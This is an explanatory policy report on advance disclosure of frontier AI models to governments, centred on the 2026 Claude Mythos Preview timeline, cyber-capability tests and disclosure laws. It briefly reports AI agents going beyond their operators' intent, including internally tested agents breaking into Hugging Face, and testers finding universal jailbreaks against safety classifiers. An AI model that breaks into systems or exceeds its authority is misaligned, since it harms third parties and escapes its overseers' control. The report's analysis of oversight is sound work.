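# Telling Other Governments About a Powerful AI System Before the Public Knows

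## What is disclosed to another government, and by whom?

A company that trains a highly capable AI system knows about it weeks or months before the public does. In the meantime it may tell its own government, a foreign government, or nobody. Early notice gives a government time to prepare, which matters because some of these systems can find and exploit weaknesses in the software that banks, hospitals and ministries run on. In 2026 even allied governments complained openly about who heard first.

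In this report, the developer is the company or state body that trains an AI system, and its home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Prior knowledge is what one party knew about a system before another party heard of it, and lead time is the number of days between the first party learning of the system and the second hearing of it. Advance notice means telling a government that a system exists, or what it can do, before telling the public. Pre-release access means letting an outside body use or test the model before its release.

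### From training to release

In a hypothetical case with invented dates, an American developer finishes training a model on 1 February. During training, large numbers of computers process text and other data and adjust the model step by step. The research team and the executives know about the run, and whoever supplies the computers can guess. Even the developer cannot yet say for certain how capable the model will be.

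The developer tests the model internally throughout February. Staff run benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and try to get the model to help with cyberattacks or weapons. From this point on, the developer has definite information to disclose. If it works with outside testers, it may give them access now, some weeks later, or not at all.

Internal deployment begins on 1 March, when employees start using the model for their own work, much of which may be research on the next model. Definitions of internal deployment differ. One quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) still treats a model as internal when the company has given a few external experts access. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) define it by the kind of work instead, so a model that helps to build its successors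 counts even if the public can use it too. Outsiders see least at this stage because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, a model that only employees use leaves none of the traces that a product on the market does, such as user reports, press coverage and attention from competitors.

On 1 May the developer releases the model to selected customers only, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The staff of perhaps several dozen companies then know about it. On 1 July the developer releases the model to everyone, and a rival state's laboratories can try it the same day.

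If British testers got access to this imaginary model on 1 April, their government had a 91-day lead over any government that first heard about it on release day. The developer's own lead, counted from first internal use, was 122 days. Real gaps can be longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before releasing GPT-4.

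Some models may never be released to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that developers may have strong strategic and economic reasons to keep their best future systems internal permanently. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer on this point in the *AI Researchers' Views* interviews, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small and these are forecasts, but if such models do stay internal, governments won't learn about them from a release announcement, and a rule requiring notice a set time before release would never apply to them.

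### AISI and CAISI

Two government bodies appear again and again in this history because developers let them test models early.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before release, and its stated tasks include informing the UK and allied governments about new capabilities and risks. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and has more than 100 technical staff, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts its budget at close to $90 million, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised another £120 million in October 2026. AISI has no regulatory powers, so its early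 access to models depends on developers agreeing to provide it.

Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents from 2026 use the name CAISI. At the first renaming, MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* described the center's job as making voluntary testing agreements with developers, serving as the industry's main contact in the US government, and assessing both American and adversary systems.

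CAISI is small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Lee and Hedlin say $15 million, but the lower figure matches the "up to $10 million" that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. CAISI also has little authority, because nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. Transformer also reports that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. By November it had no permanent head, and its officials had been asked to report informally to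 a White House office. A foreign government can therefore no longer learn what CAISI has found by reading its reports, and instead has to be in contact with somebody in Washington.

### Five things to disclose

Telling a government about a model can mean disclosing at least five different things, and the developer runs a different risk with each.

The least a government can be told is that the system exists, and even this carries risks. Charnock and colleagues count knowledge of a new pre-training run (the first and longest phase of training) as sensitive business information, and they warn that competitors who see a developer shifting more of its computing power to internal research may speed up their own research. States could well react the same way to news that a rival country's company is ahead.

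The next kind of disclosure is what the system can do. A government can act on this, for instance by moving money into defending the most exposed networks. The danger for the discloser is that revealing a capability also proves it is possible, which helps anyone deciding where to put research effort. Charnock and colleagues still include capabilities among the four disclosures they would ask for first. They say developers should describe broadly how their internal models differ from the public ones, including any jump in the ability to attack computer systems. They admit that outsiders can hardly check such a report without access to the model.

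Actual or potential harm is more awkward to talk about. For example, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in September 2026 about a summer of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported them. Reporting such an incident invites blame and perhaps an investigation, and a report that explains which safeguard failed shows attackers which weakness to target. A developer that expects to publish whatever it finds may also decide not to look very hard, a worry that Charnock and colleagues raise about disclosures of internal governance.

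A government with access to a model can test it instead of relying on what the developer says. In 2026, according to The Decoder, talks with Anthropic gave Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, some insight into how Mythos Preview worked but no chance to test it, while AISI ran its own tests. Access can help the developer too. Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The testers found universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to fix the safeguards. But testers who find a way round the safeguards could also use it, and governments have agencies that would want to. American media have reported that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, obtained access to Mythos and was testing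 it, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026).

The last item is the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model responds. A file containing them is in effect the model. Someone who only has access sends requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor the traffic and cut it off. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. Some companies publish their weights, and Lee and Hedlin note that these companies then see much less of how people use or misuse the system. For a developer that keeps its weights secret, giving them to a foreign government would be a different kind of decision from sharing anything else on this list.

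### Who hears, and how

The home government is usually the first candidate to be told, and it has the most power over what happens next. That power is a reason to tell it but also a reason to hesitate, because a developer that briefs its home government may lose control of its release date. According to Transformer, in 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

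An allied government has its own testers, and the home government would also like to see its networks protected, but each additional recipient is another possible source of leaks. A rival government might use the same information to defend itself, catch up or attack. A public announcement informs every government at once, after which none has advance knowledge. Charnock and colleagues propose a short public summary and a fuller confidential version for regulators and trusted third parties. Those regulators include the EU's AI Office, which is a foreign authority for a Californian company. The proposal sorts recipients by whether they can keep information confidential. It does not consider whether they are allies or rivals, which is often the first thing governments need to settle.

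A foreign government can learn about a system officially from its developer, without any American official taking part. On 28 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research.

The other route is through the developer's home government. CAISI and AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, and in autumn 2026 Washington and Beijing apparently agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A home government can pass on only what it knows and is willing to share, and it may not know much. Lee and Hedlin's main objection to the US–China channel is that Washington may have little to report, because no federal law specifically requires American developers to tell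 it about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Since AISI informs allied governments, a third country may also hear about an American model from London before either the developer or Washington has told it anything.

Another government can also learn about a system unofficially. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities and insiders who leak milestones, and Charnock and colleagues list theft among the recognised risks to models in internal use. The developer will notice a leak to the press, but after successful espionage it and its home government may go on believing they have a lead time that no longer exists.

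### Why order matters when a model can attack computers

Timing matters more when disclosing a model that is good at finding software flaws than it does for many inventions, because defenders can use the model's findings to repair systems and attackers can use them to break in. Two governments that learn of a flaw on the same day can both repair it. If one learns a month earlier, its own systems can be secure during that month while the other's are still vulnerable, and the second government will have trouble establishing afterwards whether anyone exploited the flaw.

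The PHP flaws made public in October 2026 give an idea of the timing. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the internet, had known of an underlying weakness since 2024 but had found no way to exploit or fix it. On 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's tools, identified an exploitable flaw, and OpenAI's own researchers did so the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). For about two months OpenAI, the maintainers, security companies and government cyber agencies worked on the repair in private. They had planned to publish on 22 October, but news of the flaws got out on the 20th, 70 days after the discovery, and they released the patch the next day.

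Chainguard, a security company, made the early disclosure. Its chief executive said he broke the embargo because he believed attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws, though others in the group disputed that they were, according to 24 часа's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, which draws on Politico's account. Cloudflare, which shields many websites, had switched on protection about nine hours before the public announcement. It saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and then millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution. It is unclear how much damage the attackers did. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful exploitation by 24 October, while Amazon's security team described the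 flaw as broadly exploited.

In the PHP case, the group kept two flaws quiet, and one patch closed both. Advance notice of a model is more open-ended, because the model may go on to find hundreds of flaws in other programs, and a government can't repair them just by knowing that the model exists. Someone has to run the model against the government's own systems or pass on what it has found. OpenAI uses the term "Defender's Window" for the period when this can be done, before attackers commonly have the same abilities. The PHP case suggests that the window can be short, since another security firm, Wiz, independently found one of the flaws, also with AI tools, while the first group was still working on the repair.

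The faster models improve, the further a given delay leaves other governments behind. Narayan told Parliament that, in AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above that trend. If a developer on that trend held a model back for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a government that judged the danger by public models would see systems that could handle tasks less than half as long as the unreleased model could.

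## Who knew about Claude Mythos Preview before the public did?

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. It was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing code to exploit them. Before the announcement, Anthropic's staff had been using it for six weeks, some customers had been trying it out, and some American officials had heard about it privately. Most foreign governments seem to have learned of it from the press.

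| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using the model | 0 |
| 10 March or earlier (doubtful) | Anthropic begins warning US officials | 14 or fewer |
| 26 March | The press reports a leak | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 42 |
| 13 April | AISI publishes its test results | 48 |
| 29 April | The press reports a White House objection to wider access | 64 |
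| 11 May | OpenAI offers the European Commission access to a model of its own | 76 |
| 30–31 May | Anthropic tells the Commission that an EU agency may have access | 95–96 |

### Six weeks inside the company

Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the announcement, the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use an early version widely. The review checked whether the model behaved as Anthropic intended, to give some assurance that it would not damage the company's internal computer systems. Anthropic had never held such a review at this stage before. The model passed, and internal deployment began on 24 February.

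Counting from that day, Anthropic knew about the model 30 days before any of the public heard of it and 42 days before the announcement. The company already knew during training that it had something powerful, but it may have learned later what the model could do to other people's computers. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic does not date those tests, so it could have known about this ability, the most alarming fact about the model, for less than 42 days before the announcement.

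Anthropic arguably had an occasion to tell the public about Mythos in February. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the company publishes Risk Reports about its models. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February, the day Mythos was first deployed internally, and Anthropic apparently published a Risk Report that day. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. After the System Card came out, critics asked why the report had not included Mythos. The policy extends Risk Reports to internally deployed models when the company determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

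The 24-hour review is the critics' best evidence. Anthropic held its first such review because it was concerned about its own infrastructure, so it already suspected an unusual risk. But the rule applies only once the company has "determined" that the risk exists, and on the first day of internal use Anthropic may have only suspected it. In April, Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risks from the model were low, although it rated the risk from misaligned behaviour higher than for earlier models. A deliberate dodge is also less likely because Anthropic could have avoided the question by starting internal use a day later.

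The omission looks defensible under the policy's wording, mainly because it leaves the judgement to Anthropic. The policy did require the company to discuss a "significantly more capable" model once it released one, and Anthropic did so in the System Card. Until then, a foreign official who read the February report carefully would have had no reason to think that Anthropic had anything stronger than Opus 4.6.

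### The leak

The public first heard of the model on 26 March, when Fortune reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The company's publishing software made uploaded files public by default, and close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who searched for them. Two security researchers, one at the firm LayerX and one at Cambridge, examined the material. Anthropic, which blamed human error, closed the store after Fortune contacted it. It is unclear whether anyone else, such as a foreign intelligence service, had found the files earlier.

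The draft contained much of what a government would want to know. Anthropic had finished training the model and considered it well ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. The company expected more models that could exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them, and it planned to give defenders access first. When Fortune asked, Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that a small group of "early access customers" was already testing it. Those customers, whom Anthropic didn't name, knew about the model before any government that learned of it from the press.

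The same files described a retreat in the English countryside where the heads of European companies would meet policymakers and try out unreleased Claude capabilities. Nolan does not say whether these included Mythos. Either way, Anthropic was prepared to show unreleased work to European executives when, as far as is known, it had told few if any European governments about its most capable model.

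### What American officials heard

Anthropic briefed people in Washington before the announcement, but the dates are unclear. On 29 March, three days after the leak, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning "top government officials" that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The column named no agency and gave no starting date. On 10 April, Fortune (2026), crediting Axios, wrote that the warnings had gone out "at least a month ago", which would mean 10 March or earlier.

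That is weak evidence, because the Axios column contains no such date. If Fortune is right, the US government knew about Mythos at least 16 days before the public did. If not, some of the officials may have read about it in the press before they heard from Anthropic.

Anthropic has named CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as two of the bodies it briefed before 7 April, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. CISA helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services. Anthropic also said it had offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not tell whether the government had accepted. The exact dates of the briefings and how much they contained are not known.

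Access was uneven even within the home government. CISA, which advises American infrastructure companies on cyber threats, had been briefed on the model, but on 21 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said that the agency still could not use it. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, was using the model, CAISI was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was negotiating for it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the Trump administration, but it is unclear whether this contributed to its lack of access.

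Relations between Anthropic and Washington were poor. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. A federal court in California suspended the designation on 24 March, two days before the leak, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Anthropic was briefing parts of the US government while fighting another part in court. The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, was soon using an Anthropic product despite the department's earlier designation.

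Senior economic officials had heard enough about the model by early April to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major American banks to an urgent meeting about it, apparently on the day it launched, according to heise online's *Anthropic AI Mythos*, which cites a Bloomberg report. Ten days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House, where the administration wanted wider access for its own agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

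### Project Glasswing and its critics

Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access for defensive cybersecurity work. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

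Anthropic restricted the model mainly because the skills that make it useful to defenders would be equally useful to attackers. It also expected similar capabilities to spread before long, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and it wanted to give the owners of important software a head start on repairs. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The restriction was voluntary, and Anthropic states in a footnote to the System Card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it.

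Some security experts and open-source developers thought a general release would have been safer because every defender could then have used the model, not only those Anthropic had picked. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that, whatever the right decision was, it was striking how much everyone depended on the judgement of a few private actors. OpenAI took a different approach in April, offering a somewhat weaker cybersecurity model to thousands of vetted defenders.

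A small group in a private online forum also got access to the model without permission on launch day, The Next Web reported, so they were using it before most allied governments were.

Others doubted that the model was as special as Anthropic claimed. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he also thought that the people worrying about the implications were right. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos's discoveries. Fort's result makes that flaw a less convincing example, but it is weaker evidence about the model as a whole. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than searching an operating system for one, and Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found, exploited and documented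 the flaw without human help.

A later objection was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI discussed this objection in a review of the public evidence. The comparison suggests that Anthropic's lead over its competitors was short, but it is poor evidence that either model was harmless, because safeguards or earlier repairs may have prevented a catastrophe.

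In early April, no foreign government except Britain's had a good way to settle this argument. The others had Anthropic's word, the word of partners who had agreed to take part in the launch, and the doubts of people who mostly hadn't used the model either.

### Britain's head start

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* on Monday 13 April, six days after the announcement. The testers describe the model as a step up over earlier frontier models in a field that was already advancing quickly. The model solved 73% of their expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

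AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete every step, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. The test is independent evidence against the view that the launch was only publicity, but it left part of Anthropic's warning unproven.

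British ministers could use the findings at once. Narayan, the AI minister, said the government had acted on them, and two days after AISI published, the government sent business leaders an open letter about the risk. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, commented that few governments have ever moved so fast on a frontier AI development.

The speed suggests that AISI had the model before 7 April. Anthropic's System Card, dated the same day, mentions government organisations among the outside testers but does not name them. It is unclear when AISI first got access, so outsiders cannot calculate Britain's lead over its neighbours, though it lasted for weeks at least.

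AISI still had access in May, when it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. By then, a government that had studied only the April results would have had an outdated picture of the model.

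### The rest of Europe in April

Other European governments had far less information. In the week after the announcement, Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The EU's AI Office dealt regularly with Anthropic under the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models, but Politico got no answer on whether those discussions covered Mythos.

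The survey covered eight agencies, and officials who didn't confirm a contact may still have had one. Gizmodo interpreted Politico's report as saying that some of the agencies had seen a limited preview, though it is unclear what kind. The Decoder reported only "limited visibility", which could mean just a conversation. Neither outlet reported that any of the eight agencies had tested the model.

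According to The Decoder, Anthropic chose Britain over the others because the EU had no counterpart to AISI at the same technical level. AISI had tested at least 16 models and could pay its researchers above normal civil service rates, whereas the EU's AI Office, with more than 125 staff, had struggled to fill important posts. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, told Politico that the reason was legal, since Anthropic had not put the model on the European market and doing so would have brought binding obligations. The two explanations are compatible, but the remedy for the first is to hire better testers, and for the second to change when the law applies.

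The difference in access soon affected banks. JPMorgan Chase had access from the launch and could use the model to search its own systems for flaws. On 16 April, German banks were still discussing the risk with the authorities, including the central bank and the financial regulator BaFin, and European Central Bank supervisors were preparing to question bankers about it, according to The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026). BaFin had no means of looking for the flaws itself, so it could say little more than that firms should be ready to fix newly discovered flaws quickly.

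### Washington objects to a longer list

Later in April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access. On 29 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed this. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports the two reasons officials gave.

The White House had two reasons for blocking wider access to Mythos Preview, the risk of misuse and limited computing power. Officials feared that giving 120 organisations access would slow the service down for the government's own users, including the NSA. Several officials, including David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson rejected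 this in a statement to Axios for *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint" and adding that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more parties.

Anthropic had itself used the security argument when it restricted the model, and the unauthorised access on launch day had made that argument more persuasive. The argument about computing power gives a home government that already uses a model a reason to keep everyone else off it, including allied agencies it trusts completely. The plan Washington opposed concerned companies, and it is unclear whether the objection also held up requests from European governments.

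Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive action that would let more federal agencies use Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's designation. Its opposition to the longer list did not last. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that by 2 June Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, twice the number it had proposed in April, after what the company described as several weeks of close work with the US government and others.

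### The Commission keeps asking

The European Commission had been pressing for access since April. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states also wanted it. According to The Next Web, they had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments relied on every day, but no European institution could see the findings. Anthropic usually answered that the model was too easy to misuse, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

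In May, Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office confirmed that its talks with Anthropic had not led to access, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Her staff had analysed the model as well as they could without access and were concerned about its capabilities. On 11 May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. The offer made Anthropic's refusal harder to defend as necessary, because a direct competitor with comparable cyber capabilities had decided it could give the Commission access. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to appear more cooperative, and an offer of access does not establish how much a regulator will be able to test.

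Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. Over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. This was more than seven weeks after the announcement and about three months after Anthropic's own staff had started using the model. ENISA could not start testing until September, partly because the US government restricted foreign access in the meantime, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, which ENISA did not get.

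## What must a developer or a government disclose today, and to whom?

When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, no federal law specifically required the company to tell the US government what the model could do. Most foreign rules would have applied only once Anthropic offered the model to customers abroad. But the company was subject to a California law that requires large developers to send a state emergency office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

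The table lists the main rules and promises. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Planned release of a "covered frontier model" to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before that release | US federal agencies | Access to the model | Nondisclosure terms | None (voluntary) |
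| CAISI testing agreements | A major new model | None made public | CAISI | Access for testing | Set by each agreement | None (voluntary) |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Training or deploying frontier models | Auditor by 31 December 2026, board review by 31 January 2027 | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Whether safety controls work | None specified | None (voluntary) |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident; assessment of risk from internal use; release | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; every three months by default; by release | State Office of Emergency Services; the public at release | Incident report; risk summary; transparency report | Reports to the state exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
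| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | State office for AI developers | Description of the incident | Redactions allowed in published documents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Training computation reaches the threshold, or will; serious incident | Two weeks; without undue delay | European Commission; national authorities where appropriate | Evidence on the threshold; incident and remedies | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
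| EU code of practice | Release in the EU; serious incident | Normally by release; 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Report on risks and safeguards; incident report | As under the AI Act | None of its own |
| China's generative AI rules | Public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Filing within 10 working days of launch | Cyberspace Administration | Algorithm details and a security assessment | Officials must protect trade secrets | Warnings, suspension, fines under related laws |

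### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for seeing powerful models early. A developer that takes part can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". Access for only two days would also fit this wording. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public hears of it. If the framework had existed in March, and Anthropic's early-access customers had counted as trusted partners, the government would have had access before they did.

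A May draft had provided for 90 days. Many companies wanted less time because models improve so quickly, according to Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026).

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of cyber capabilities, so a foreign government can't tell from public documents whether a given model should already have been given to the US government. The developer and the federal government choose the trusted partners together. The order doesn't mention allies, and when the framework was ready in August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

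The order also provides for nondisclosure terms to protect what developers hand over. Depending on how officials and companies write them, these terms could stop an American agency from sharing what it learns with an ally without the developer's consent.

The White House has kept the framework secret. It showed selected companies the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory, Axios reported. People briefed on the contents told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. It limits who may use a model during the review and requires detailed logs of access. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to release, which lets testers see a nearly finished product but gives up much of the government's potential lead time.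 The White House's cyber office later declined to release key documents about the framework to a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In practice, the order may never apply to a model that a company keeps internal. The developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, but the 30-day period applies only if the developer plans to release the model to someone else.

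### CAISI's agreements and the White House accord

CAISI's agreements with developers predate the order. In August 2024 the centre announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies, so the agreements provided for an ally as a testing partner from the start.

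In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models for national security testing. Gold found that the announcement was no longer on the department's website by the time Trump signed the order. The centre's leadership has also changed often, so a foreign institute that relies on personal contacts there has had to keep making new ones. The centre dismissed a director within days of hiring them in April, and the successor resigned after a few months, according to an Associated Press report published by N+ as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.

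On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

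- technical controls on models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

No government, American or foreign, is among the recipients. The accord also doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

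The accord applies while a model is still in training. OpenAI has already cited it in giving four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine some models that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI expects reports to follow, so a foreign government may learn something about these models whenever the evaluators and the company publish.

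### State laws and internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly than any of the federal arrangements. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months by default, but can set another reasonable schedule.

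A quarterly summary can easily come too late to count as advance notice. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after internal deployment began, so a summary due at the end of a three-month period might have reached California officials after the press had reported on the model. The duty also covers only assessments that the developer makes. But it could matter much more for a model that stays internal for a year.

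SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients.

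In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported that state laws did not cover the break-in. Under SB 53, for example, even a serious break-in at another company may not qualify as an incident, because most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

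California sued OpenAI over the attack in November under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint also shows a practical weakness in incident deadlines that run from discovery. By OpenAI's own account, it realised that it had lost control of the agents only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later, so a 15-day deadline would not have started until then.

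New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Both laws give American officials information that a foreign government would want, but neither requires those officials to share it.

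### Brussels and Beijing

The EU AI Act requires American companies to report to a foreign authority. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets or will meet the criterion for "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before they start training, since they plan large runs in advance. The Commission could therefore, in principle, learn of a model months before its release and before the developer knows what the model can do.

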